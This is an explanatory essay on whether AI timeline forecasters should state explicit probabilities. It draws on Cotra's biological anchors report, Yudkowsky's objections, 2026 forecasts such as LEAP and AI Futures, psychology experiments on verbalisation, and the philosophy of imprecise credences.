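# Should forecasters publish explicit probabilities about AI progress?

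## Expectations, probability distributions and how the dispute began

An AI timeline is a person's expectation of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. The milestone might be a system that does all the coding at an AI company, or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work, which forecasters define differently. Many people who think about the subject have a strong sense of whether the milestone is near or far before they have a number for it. Since about 2020, researchers, forecasting platforms and survey organisations have increasingly published such judgements as explicit probabilities. Supporters of the practice argue that readers can compare a stated probability with other people's and check it against events. Critics reply that the number may be worse than the judgement behind it, that it changes with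 the wording of the question, and that readers trust it more than they should.

### Three decisions

Someone who has an expectation but no number has to decide whether to turn the expectation into a probability, whether to publish it, and in what form. Arguments about timelines often don't separate these decisions.

A forecaster can turn an expectation into a number privately, by writing down "40% by 2030" and using it only to check whether their own plans make sense. Any gain or loss is then in the forecaster's own thinking. There is a small example in the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a post by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. One commenter first placed his views between those of two of the group's members. After looking again at his own numbers, he decided that he was close to one of the two, and remarked that his views were not very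 stable on reflection. Checking his numbers may have helped him correct a careless statement, or the numbers may have been no more stable than the statement.

Publishing a forecast has effects that have little to do with how good the forecast is. A published date can frighten people, tie the forecaster's reputation to an outcome, or give a critic something definite to correct. Publishing and quantifying are separate choices. Some people keep a careful distribution to themselves, while others announce that AGI is coming soon without ever having put a probability on it. If numbers distort intuitions, forecasters can therefore still publish their intuitions without numbers. The risk of frightening readers is also no reason to avoid working out dates in private.

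Forecasters have the most options when choosing the form of a forecast. The simplest form is a year. The investor Nathan Benaich published the *State of AI Report* on 8 October 2026 with nine predictions for the next twelve months, ending with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the prediction doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone will grade it a year later. Forecasters rarely notice such gaps when they write. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe the same problem with dates in a passage from their book *Superforecasting*, which a reader quoted in a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten. They explain that everyone shares a rough sense of the period in question, so nobody states it, and people start to disagree about what the forecast meant once their memories fade.

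Other forms of forecast include only some of the parts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the AI company Anthropic telling the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. The quoted passage gives a time window and describes the systems (intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines) but gives no probability. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, has expressed likelihood in words. According to the introduction to his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano 2026), he thinks much faster gains in capability are likely "within the next year or two".

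A scenario is different from both an expectation and a probability distribution. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, narrates the arrival of superhuman AI in dated steps. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague statement is more likely to turn out true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to work with, even if any particular one is unlikely. Readers can easily mistake such a story for its author's central estimate. In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, an online debate between forecasters, one participant had to explain that a scenario he had offered there was a thought experiment, meant to show how the others would react to different kinds of evidence. His median at the time was about a year later than the scenario.

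### How to read a distribution

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%. A forecaster who divides credence among all the years in which a milestone could arrive, and assigns the rest to "never", has a probability distribution. Adding up the probabilities year by year produces a cumulative distribution, a curve showing the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year.

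Suppose that late in 2026 someone holds the beliefs in the second column below. The last column shows the same curve shifted later by one year.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year | The same, with the curve one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| 2028 | 11% | 23% | 12% |
| 2029 | 9% | 32% | 23% |
| 2030 | 8% | 40% | 32% |
| 2031 | 7% | 47% | 40% |
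| 2032 | 6% | 53% | 47% |
| Later | 37% | 90% | 90% |
| Never | 10% | – | – |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median is 2032, the year in which the cumulative probability of arrival first passes 50%. This forecaster could honestly give a timeline of either one year or six.

The mean, which is the average of the years weighted by their probabilities, is undefined because "never" has no year to put into the average. A forecaster can calculate a mean from only the cases in which the milestone arrives, but it depends heavily on the far tail. This mean is about 2036 if the 37% of later arrivals fall in 2045 on average, and about 2054 if they fall in 2090. The forecaster's median and beliefs about the next six years are the same in both cases.

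Koby Lewis discussed this ambiguity in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 April 2026. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI experts clarify AGI timeline definitions, favoring median over mean*, Lewis says people who state a timeline often don't specify whether they mean the expected value, the median or some other percentile, and argues that the median or a percentile is more practical when AGI might never come.

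Comparing medians can still overstate or understate how much two people disagree. Moving the whole curve one year later moves the median from 2032 to 2033, but the probability of arrival by the end of 2030 falls only from 40% to 32%. For most purposes two people with these curves believe nearly the same thing, though in conversation they would have "different timelines". Someone who is certain that the milestone will arrive between 2031 and 2033 may share the median of 2032 but give no chance of arrival by the end of 2030. For anyone who has to prepare for 2030, that is a very large disagreement with the original curve's 40%.

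Medians also shift when nobody has changed their mind. If 2027 ends without the milestone, the forecaster in the table removes the 12% and rescales the other 88 points. The new median is the year by which half of those points, 44, have accumulated. The years 2028 to 2032 contain only 41, so the median moves to 2033 at the earliest. The forecaster has only applied the original distribution, though a headline could describe the change as backing down.

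A similar confusion arose over *AI 2027*. The median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved from 2027 to 2028 between the start of the project and publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his mode, and adds that changing it would have been annoying. When the authors later published longer medians, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *Independent* compared them with the old modal year and so overstated the change, according to the summary of the authors' correction in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In the invented example above, the same mistake would make an unchanged forecast look like a five-year delay.

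### Cotra's report and Yudkowsky's reply

The dispute over whether to state such numbers took its present shape in 2020 and 2021. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or the computation evolution performed in producing brains. The report is known for these comparisons, called "biological anchors". She then projected how much algorithmic progress would reduce the requirement, how fast computation would become cheaper, and how much developers would be willing to spend. She combined these estimates into a probability, for each year,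 that somebody could afford a sufficient training run, with a median near 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in December 2021. He attacked the method, arguing that the computation biology uses is a poor guide to what an artificial system that works differently will need, and he declined to offer his own distribution. His refusal touched all three decisions. He thought that naming particular years was harmful, feared that his probabilities would be worse than the intuitions they came from, and worried about how voicing even his feelings on the matter would affect other people. He conceded that his outward behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. Readers therefore learned roughly which side of Cotra's median he was on, but not how much probability he gave to any particular year.

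Many others kept publishing numbers. In 2023 Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then at the research institute Epoch, debated their forecasts in *AI Timelines*. Each gave a median estimate of when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Different definitions could not explain the gap, because all three were forecasting the same milestone.

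### Published timelines in 2026

The 2026 figures are harder to compare, since almost every one has its own milestone and conditions. The largest recent survey of this kind is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's results from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote to the same post instead sets the bar at top human performance.) The panel's questions were also indirect.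 Respondents estimated how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, in which year.

The median expert put 80% on that agreement. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065; the superforecasters' median year was 2047. Lee gives 2050 as the panel's median in an opening summary but leaves out the 80%. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because medians across a panel do not multiply exactly as one person's probabilities do.

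The AI Futures Project is at the other end, and its forecast dates have changed considerably within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August another member, Brendan Halstead, put the probability of reaching it at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, after deciding that the model's figures of 70% and nearly 90% were too confident.

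In the newest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human research team without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the group's most aggressive, had given a 50% chance of reaching that milestone before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The group's main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, from which they infer that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's model-based distribution gave a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

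These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. This assumption was less clear before August, when the AI Futures Project admitted that its supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its authors were explicitly assuming no such slowdowns. It decided that its future forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who expects governments or companies to intervene would have to push the dates back, and the published curves do not show how far.

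Several individual and collective estimates fall between these two groups. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, responded to the November update by putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he separates that date from a later one, when AI actually does half of those jobs, and calls the interval the "diffusion gap". In early 2026, the community on the forecasting platform Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), a secondary source that does not state the definition used. The dates seem to fit Metaculus's long-running question on the first "general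 AI system", whose rules also require some robotic skill, including assembling a model car, whereas LEAP's definition has no physical requirements.

Differences of definition explain some of this spread, but probably not most of it. AI Futures describes its white-collar milestone as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which demands more skill than LEAP's 90th percentile. Yet AI Futures gives its milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's experts gave theirs about a 20% chance by 2039. LEAP's cost limit, its requirement that a majority of panelists agree, and any slowdown its panelists expected would delay its date somewhat, but to explain the gap these delays would have to add up to more than a decade. The panel also answered about six months before the November update, in a period when most forecasts had been too slow, according to *AI wasn't overhyped.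 Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

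## The argument that an intuition is worse once it is turned into a number

Every forecast described so far began as somebody's judgement, including those produced with a model. Yudkowsky objects to turning such judgements into numbers at all, and his objection would apply even if every forecaster used the same definition of AGI and arrived at the same date. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) fears that stated probabilities "will be stupider than my intuitions if I try to put weight on them".

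He doesn't develop the thought there. Most of the reasoning behind it is in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, an essay he published in July 2008. Together the two pieces contain an argument with three premises:

1. An intuition draws on more information than its owner can state.
2. Translating the intuition into a number loses some of that information.
3. Once the number exists, its owner reasons from the number instead of the intuition.

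If all three premises are true, someone who works out a probability of AGI by 2030 will think less well about the subject afterwards. The third premise is important because a number that summarises an intuition badly does no harm to a forecaster who keeps consulting the intuition. Yudkowsky includes this condition himself when he worries about what happens if he puts weight on the number.

### What the premises claim

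Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise with catching a ball. A fielder could in principle write down a probability distribution over landing spots, revise it after each glance, and calculate which muscle movements have the best expected result, but he would almost certainly drop the ball. The brain has nonverbal mechanisms for this task, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to prefer expressing uncertainty in words unless the verbal parts of the brain happen to be better at the problem. He thinks probability theory still applies to the fielder, since someone who chooses inconsistently between a bet on the ball and a bet on a die will accept combinations of bets that lose for certain. But a fielder has more reason to care about catching the ball than about having consistent probabilities.

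For the second premise, Yudkowsky points out that a person who translates a gut feeling into "one in a thousand" shouldn't expect such events to happen about once in a thousand times, because brains are not that well calibrated. His rule is that "numbers should come from numbers". A conference talk about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, prompted the essay. The speaker put at least a 1 in 1,000 chance on an error in the papers showing that the machine was safe, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance on the machine destroying the world if there was an error. The product is at least a one in a million chance of destroying the world. Yudkowsky would have accepted the same argument in words. He objected that the figures made shaky reasoning look authoritative, and that they created the illusion that another physics paper could bring the risk down, when no paper can remove the possibility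 that the analysis is wrong. He would have preferred a debate about whether to ban, as a general rule, experiments that nobody can prove safe beyond doubt.

Turning an intuition into a number can also add something that wasn't part of the intuition. In 2021 Yudkowsky invoked "Platt's law", a half-joking generalisation that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away. Cotra's median was about thirty years away when she wrote her report, and he suspected that the report's adjustable parameters had let her estimate settle on a figure that sounds reasonable.

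He states the third premise most directly when discussing models. He imagines someone who calculates that destroying the world takes an IQ of 200, that the smartest people have about 190, and that the danger therefore begins in fifteen years. In his view, adding error bars to this model wouldn't help, and the right response is to "chuck it out the window" so that it has no influence on one's thinking.

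One person's published number can also displace another person's intuition. In the dialogue that makes up most of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character called Humbali insists that anyone who might be wrong should move towards Open Philanthropy's estimate of 2050, since a wider distribution expresses less confidence. Yudkowsky answers with a much wider distribution, whose median is 50,000 years away. It implies a probability of about 99% that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali has to call overconfident. A wider distribution can therefore still be overconfident, and readers who are unsure of their own view have no general reason to adopt a published one as their default. Yudkowsky had recently met someone who was puzzled, even offended, that he hadn't adopted one.

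In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky made an exception for probabilities with any numerical foundation, which he thought would usually be better than a vague feeling because humans are terrible statisticians. Cotra's report seems to qualify, since she calculated her probabilities from other estimated quantities, but he rejected it in the later essay. Someone who accepts both essays has hardly any legitimate source for a number, because they must consider gut feelings too poor a basis and the best-known model's inputs wrong.

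People who defend intuition often also claim that it takes all things into account, while a formal model takes only some. Cotra would have agreed about her model. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, by Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, quotes passages in which she warns that being able to afford the computation is not the same as having the system. She expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, when data, testing or regulation might still cause delays, and to understate the chance by 2075, when researchers would probably have found another route. After weighing many such considerations in her head, she decided that the output was reasonable as a rough central estimate. The figure that Yudkowsky attacked therefore already reflected an all-things-considered judgement. The claim is a good reason not to adopt a model's raw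 output, but it is not a reason to avoid stating a probability, because people can also express an all-things-considered judgement as a percentage.

### Experiments with faces, jam and basketball

Psychologists have found effects that resemble the second and third premises. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* describes a 1990 experiment in which Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Half of them described the robber in words, and then everyone tried to pick him out of a line-up of eight photographs. Those who had described him did worse, an effect now known as verbal overshadowing.

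Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment using a preregistered plan in *Registered Replication Report*, which gives the original difference as 25%. The new difference was only 4% when participants described the robber straight after the video, and 16% when they described him after a 20-minute delay. The effect is real but depends heavily on timing. It also appears with other materials. In *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, both age groups made fewer correct identifications after describing the culprit.

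These results bear mainly on the third premise. The participants still remembered the face when they reached the line-up, but describing it had made them worse at using that memory. *Remembering Social Events* reports that most research suggests the stored memory does not change. Describing a face puts people into a detail-oriented way of thinking, which they carry over into the recognition task. If something similar happens to forecasters, an intuition is not lost when it is turned into a number, and a forecaster might recover it by doing something else for a while. But a published probability is harder to put out of mind than a spoken description, because other people keep quoting it.

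*Let's talk about faces* comes closer to measuring how much is lost by putting an impression into words. Participants had to work out by talking whether they were looking at photographs of the same person. They were right 72% of the time, 10% lower than for individuals who could see both pictures. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the loss was substantial, but a good deal of the information got through. The participants also did slightly worse on a later face-matching test that involved no talking, possibly because they were tired.

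In two other studies, some people gave reasons for their judgements before making them. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate five strawberry jams that expert tasters had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of about 0.55 with the experts' ranking. Among students who first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam, the correlation was about 0.11. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people list whichever reasons are easy to put into words and then adjust their preferences to match, which is very close to Yudkowsky's third premise. In 1999 Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine asked self-described basketball experts to predict upcoming games. Those who analysed their reasons beforehand picked fewer winners than those who didn't.

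The basketball study is the only one of these experiments about predicting the future, but it gives Yudkowsky little direct support. In both studies, the more accurate group also had to give an explicit answer. The students rated each jam, and the basketball fans named a winner. The difference was that the less accurate group also had to explain its reasons. The results therefore count against writing out one's reasons before making a forecast, and provide almost no evidence against attaching a number to it. If they carried over to AI timelines, a long report with reasons for every parameter would be riskier than a one-line probability from the gut, and a forecaster who published pages of reasons but no number would have kept the part that made people less accurate.

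### When an intuition deserves trust

These results probably don't carry over to forecasts about AGI. A person tasting jam gets the relevant information immediately, and a basketball fan may have watched hundreds of games and learned each result the same evening. Both had well-trained intuitions that analysis could disturb, but forecasters have never seen AGI arrive, so they haven't had that kind of feedback.

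Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied skilled intuition in people such as firefighters. They expected to disagree about when to trust expert intuition, but in a joint article in 2009 they agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for the available cues to be a reliable guide to what happens next, and the person needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders and experienced nurses often meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally don't, though they may feel just as confident. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound.

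Predicting when AGI will arrive meets neither condition, which considerably weakens the first premise. Turning an intuition into a number can only lose information that the intuition contains. A fielder would lose a great deal by switching to explicit probabilities, but someone whose sense of AGI timing has never been corrected may have little to lose. In irregular environments, simple formulas often do at least as well as experts because they weigh weak evidence the same way every time. This doesn't help AGI forecasters much, because such formulas are built from records of past cases, and AGI has none.

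A partial exception is a researcher who tests every new model and guesses beforehand what it will be able to do, because they get feedback within months. They could have a well-trained intuition about the next model, and that intuition is more useful for predicting AGI if AGI is close. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that anyone who can predict when AGI will arrive should first be able to make bold predictions about nearer events.

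Yudkowsky's own record on timing is not obviously reassuring. As a young man he spray-painted "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt, and he now thinks the correct answer at the time was "I don't know". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* lists evidence that he has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career. But he says people in general will be bad at this problem until the end is near, and perhaps even then, and that they should adopt policies which work with no more than two years' warning. He allows that his intuition may be poor, but expects the number to be worse. The experiments don't settle whether he is right about that for a task on which both the intuition and the number are probably poor.

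### Replies in favour of stating the number

Karnofsky published his reply about three weeks after Yudkowsky's essay. He disputed the use of Platt's law, doubting that a trend line through past forecasts would fall especially close to thirty years. But he mainly argued that Yudkowsky had mistaken the purpose of the report, which was meant to inform a person's timeline, not replace it. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, ten years later than the report's, and he knew several people who had read the same analysis and come away with medians of 15 years or less. He told readers whose short timelines had nothing to do with biological anchors that the report gave them no positive argument for changing their minds, which is close to what Yudkowsky had told Humbali.

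Karnofsky and his acquaintances ended up further apart than one would expect if published numbers simply replaced intuitions. Halstead also kept his own judgment separate from the numbers when he departed from his group's model in August. This evidence is weak, because nobody recorded what these people believed before they saw the figures, and all of them may have moved part of the way toward the published numbers. In his reply, Karnofsky defended the report but did not answer the more general fear that a person's own probabilities are worse than the intuitions they come from. He left what others had called the "meta-level core thing" for a possible later post.

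A stronger objection is that people can't learn from an expectation they never state. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a forum thread from December 2025, argued that people with very short timelines should announce them loudly, partly so that they can be corrected if nothing happens. For example, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an Astral Codex Ten retrospective on Cotra's report, concludes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, but that events have mostly supported the assumptions that her contemporaries challenged. Readers could judge the date and the assumptions separately only because she had written down both.

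Yudkowsky has a partial defence here. He says he moves his timelines slightly later because he has noticed that events unfold more slowly than he guesses, which is an update made without probabilities. But he could notice the pattern only by remembering roughly what he had expected, and at least one of those expectations named a specific year. People can also misremember a vague expectation in their own favour. Someone who expected AGI "fairly soon" in 2015 can remember that in 2026 as five years or as fifteen.

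He concedes in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* that translating feelings into numbers has another benefit, since it may expose inconsistencies. In his own case, a device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the collider did, yet he doubted that he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider is safe" and be wrong only once. He admitted that these attitudes conflict but declined to fix them by changing a number, which he compared to scribbling on one of two conflicting maps until they match. That seems right, but he would have had trouble finding the conflict without the numbers, and nothing forced him to act on the numbers once he had found it.

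This suggests a compromise in which a forecaster makes a decision by intuition, writes down a probability afterwards, and reconsiders both if they clash. The probability can still be recorded and checked later. The timing results on verbal overshadowing give some reason to keep the two steps apart, though they come from a very different task. The compromise works best in private, because a reader who sees "30% by 2030" will usually take it as the forecaster's considered view, and people who repeat the figure may leave out a note saying that the forecaster relies on something else. If Yudkowsky is right that an intuition gets worse when it is turned into a number, that reader gets the worse of the two judgements. He doesn't object to every dated statement. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge said that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and Yudkowsky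 calls this a more serious and sensible way to phrase an estimate than Vinge's headline figure of thirty years.

### Reading a forecast from conduct

Some critics think that Yudkowsky can't opt out of forecasting, because a person who declines to state a forecast still has to act on one. He largely agrees. He says that he must have some implicit probability distribution or, to the extent that he doesn't act as if he has one, must be acting incoherently and defeating his own purposes. In *The Bayesian Mindset*, Karnofsky likewise says that the theorems about rational choice require people only to act as if they had probabilities, not to write them down. The theorems therefore give no reason to publish a number, but they suggest that an observer could infer one from a person's actions.

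Several people have tried to infer Yudkowsky's timelines from what he has said. Karnofsky inferred a median between 2025 and 2040 from the dialogue in which Yudkowsky admitted to one well before 2050. The most detailed attempt is in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), a thread he opened on 20 December. In it he asked people to challenge his belief that Open Philanthropy's timelines had been badly wrong and had influenced its funding. He argued in the comments that it is better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of things that are wrong. A critic replied that he had never said only "I don't know". The critic cited a bet, a tweet and years of rebukes aimed mostly at people with long timelines, and inferred a median of about 2028 to 2030 for AI capable of destroying humanity.

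In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. Since nobody can collect after the end of the world, Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200 if the world survives. Without interest, Yudkowsky's side is a good deal for anyone who puts the chance of doom above 50%. But at 3% interest, $200 due in thirteen years is worth only about $136 at the start, and the threshold falls to roughly 27%. At 5.5% it is worth about $100, so even someone with no fear of AI would break even. Yudkowsky was also half joking, and has said that the bet doesn't necessarily represent a strong view. Cotra once misread the terms as two-to-one odds and inferred that his probability was above two-thirds. If one of the most careful forecasters in the field can misread a plain cash bet by that much, vaguer conduct will be even harder to interpret.

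In the tweet, posted in December 2022 just after the release of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky guessed that AGI would take surprisingly long from there, and added that parents conceiving that day "may have a fair chance" of their child living to see kindergarten. The child would start kindergarten in September 2028. The critic took "a fair chance" to mean 50%, which he called a generous interpretation, and arrived at a median of late 2028. Nearly all of that precision comes from his reading of the phrase, since taking it to mean 70% would imply a later median.

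Plans are not much easier to interpret, because they depend on what a person can usefully do as well as on what they expect. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that, judging by his actions, he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years, partly because there was very little he could do in less than eight. It would therefore have been a mistake to read the lower figure as his forecast about AI.

The same problem affects Yudkowsky's complaint about Open Philanthropy. According to one reply in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, many of its staff concentrated on scenarios with short timelines because they thought their work could make more difference there. Inferring their median from their grants would therefore have given too early a date. Another commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people close to the organisation, who wanted to take short timelines seriously but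 insisted on confidentiality because they feared drawing others into AI. Someone relying on public statements would have thought their timelines were longer than they were. Both accounts are recollections from years later, and there is little to check them against without dated private forecasts.

The rebukes are better evidence, at least about the direction of the error. Yudkowsky told Cotra that her timelines were too long, and he accepted in the thread that there is "a certain justice" in asking someone who calls an estimate invalid which way it is wrong. His answer amounts to a forecast that transformative AI is more than 50% likely to arrive before her median date.

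Cotra's *Biological Anchors* gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Someone with 15% by 2031 and a median of 2040 would call those dates too long, and so would someone with 50% by 2031. Both have medians well before 2050, but they would give very different advice to a person preparing for 2031. The critic in the thread thought that if dangerous AI comes after 2037, Yudkowsky's implicit forecast will turn out worse than Cotra's explicit one. Yudkowsky could reply that he never held that forecast, and his bet, his tweet and his rebukes are all too imprecise to prove him wrong.

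## Whether a forecaster has one exact probability to report

Someone can have expectations about AGI without having an exact probability that it will arrive by 2040. If an interviewer presses that person for a number and they answer "45%", they may have formed that estimate only when asked. The people who tried to infer Yudkowsky's median from his bet and his tweets all assumed that he had one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes a person's belief from what they can learn about it by introspection, and both from the answer an interviewer elicits. A forecaster who hesitates between 40% and 50% may have an exact credence that they can't detect, or may have no exact credence. A forecaster can also have more than one number to report. In a footnote to *Broad Timelines*, a forum post about AI timelines, one forecaster says they usually state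 probabilities close to the view they held before deferring to other people, so that forecasters don't all end up copying each other. Their distribution after deferring is slightly wider and has a later median.

### Credence as a betting price

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed a way to measure credence that doesn't rely on introspection. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2040 and nothing otherwise. If someone would buy or sell the ticket equally willingly at $45, their credence is 45%. (This ignores the long wait for payment, and assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to them.)

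A person's prices must also be consistent with each other. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2035, a 25% chance that it arrives between 2036 and 2045, and a 55% chance that it arrives by the end of 2045. A bettor can sell her tickets on the first two claims for $65 in total and buy a ticket on the third from her for $55, which leaves her $10 down. If AGI arrives by the end of 2045, she collects $100 on one ticket and pays out $100 on another, and if it doesn't, no ticket pays, so she loses $10 either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and nobody can construct one against a person whose prices obey the rules of probability.

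Coherence in this sense is a weak requirement. A forecaster can coherently give AGI by 2040 a probability of 5% or 95%, as long as their other credences fit, and can always be coherent while being badly calibrated. The argument also assumes that each person has a single price for buying and selling. Someone who would pay at most $30 for the ticket and sell it for no less than $60 isn't open to a guaranteed loss on it either. Ramsey himself warned that offering someone a bet may change the opinion it is supposed to measure.

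### Evidence that doesn't single out a number

Many philosophers think that a gap between the two prices is sometimes the right response to the evidence. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga 2010) disagrees, but it gives a memorable example in support of their view. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will also be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and a faster computer or a better brain wouldn't help.

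Isaac Levi argued that in such cases a person who has thought clearly can still decline to give a definite number, because any particular number would be unwarranted. Peter Walley held that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little information to base them on. James Joyce makes a similar claim about ambiguous or incomplete evidence. All three represent a person's belief with a set of probability distributions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee, in which each member has an exact opinion and the person believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' probabilities of AGI by 2040 run from 35% to 60%, the person thinks it more likely than rolling a six, but has no view on whether it is more likely than a coin landing heads.

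Joyce's main argument is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence lies behind a belief. Someone who has watched a coin land heads on about half of a hundred tosses should be about 50% confident of heads next time. Someone who knows nothing about a possibly biased coin might also say 50%. Defenders of exact credences reply that the difference appears in how each person learns, since one more toss will hardly change the first person's estimate but may change the second's a good deal. That seems a fair answer, although it doesn't explain why anyone would prefer to bet on the familiar coin. It also gives forecasters something useful to publish, namely how far a given piece of news would change their estimate.

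A harder problem for exact credences is that ignorance doesn't translate into one neutral distribution. The philosopher Jake Chandler shows this with pairs of inversely related quantities, and the same problem arises for AI dates. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AGI is between 5 and 20 years away. If she spreads her credence evenly over the years, she gets a 33% chance of arrival within ten years. She could instead consider speed, the share of the distance from today's AI to AGI that developers cover each year, which is between 5% and 20%. Arrival within ten years requires a speed of at least 10%, so if she spreads her credence evenly over the speeds, the chance is 67%. Both distributions express the same ignorance. Real forecasters know much more, so they rarely face such a large gap, but where they lack evidence they still have to choose between such distributions.

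### Adding a dollar to one prize

One test may show whether a forecaster has an exact credence. She chooses between a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2040 and a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of paying $100. If she is torn, the lottery prize is raised to $101. If she was torn because her credence in AGI by 2040 was exactly 50%, she should now prefer the lottery ticket. If she is still torn, she may not have an exact credence.

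If the forecaster has an exact credence, she can be indifferent at the start only if it is 50%, which makes both tickets worth $50. The extra dollar raises the lottery ticket's value to $50.50, so she should now prefer it. If she is still torn, no single credence explains both reactions. A range of 35% to 60% does, because the AGI ticket could then be worth anything from $35 to $60, which includes both $50 and $50.50. On this account, she would clearly favour the lottery once its prize passed $120. The increase needed to make her prefer the lottery would measure how far her range extends above 50%.

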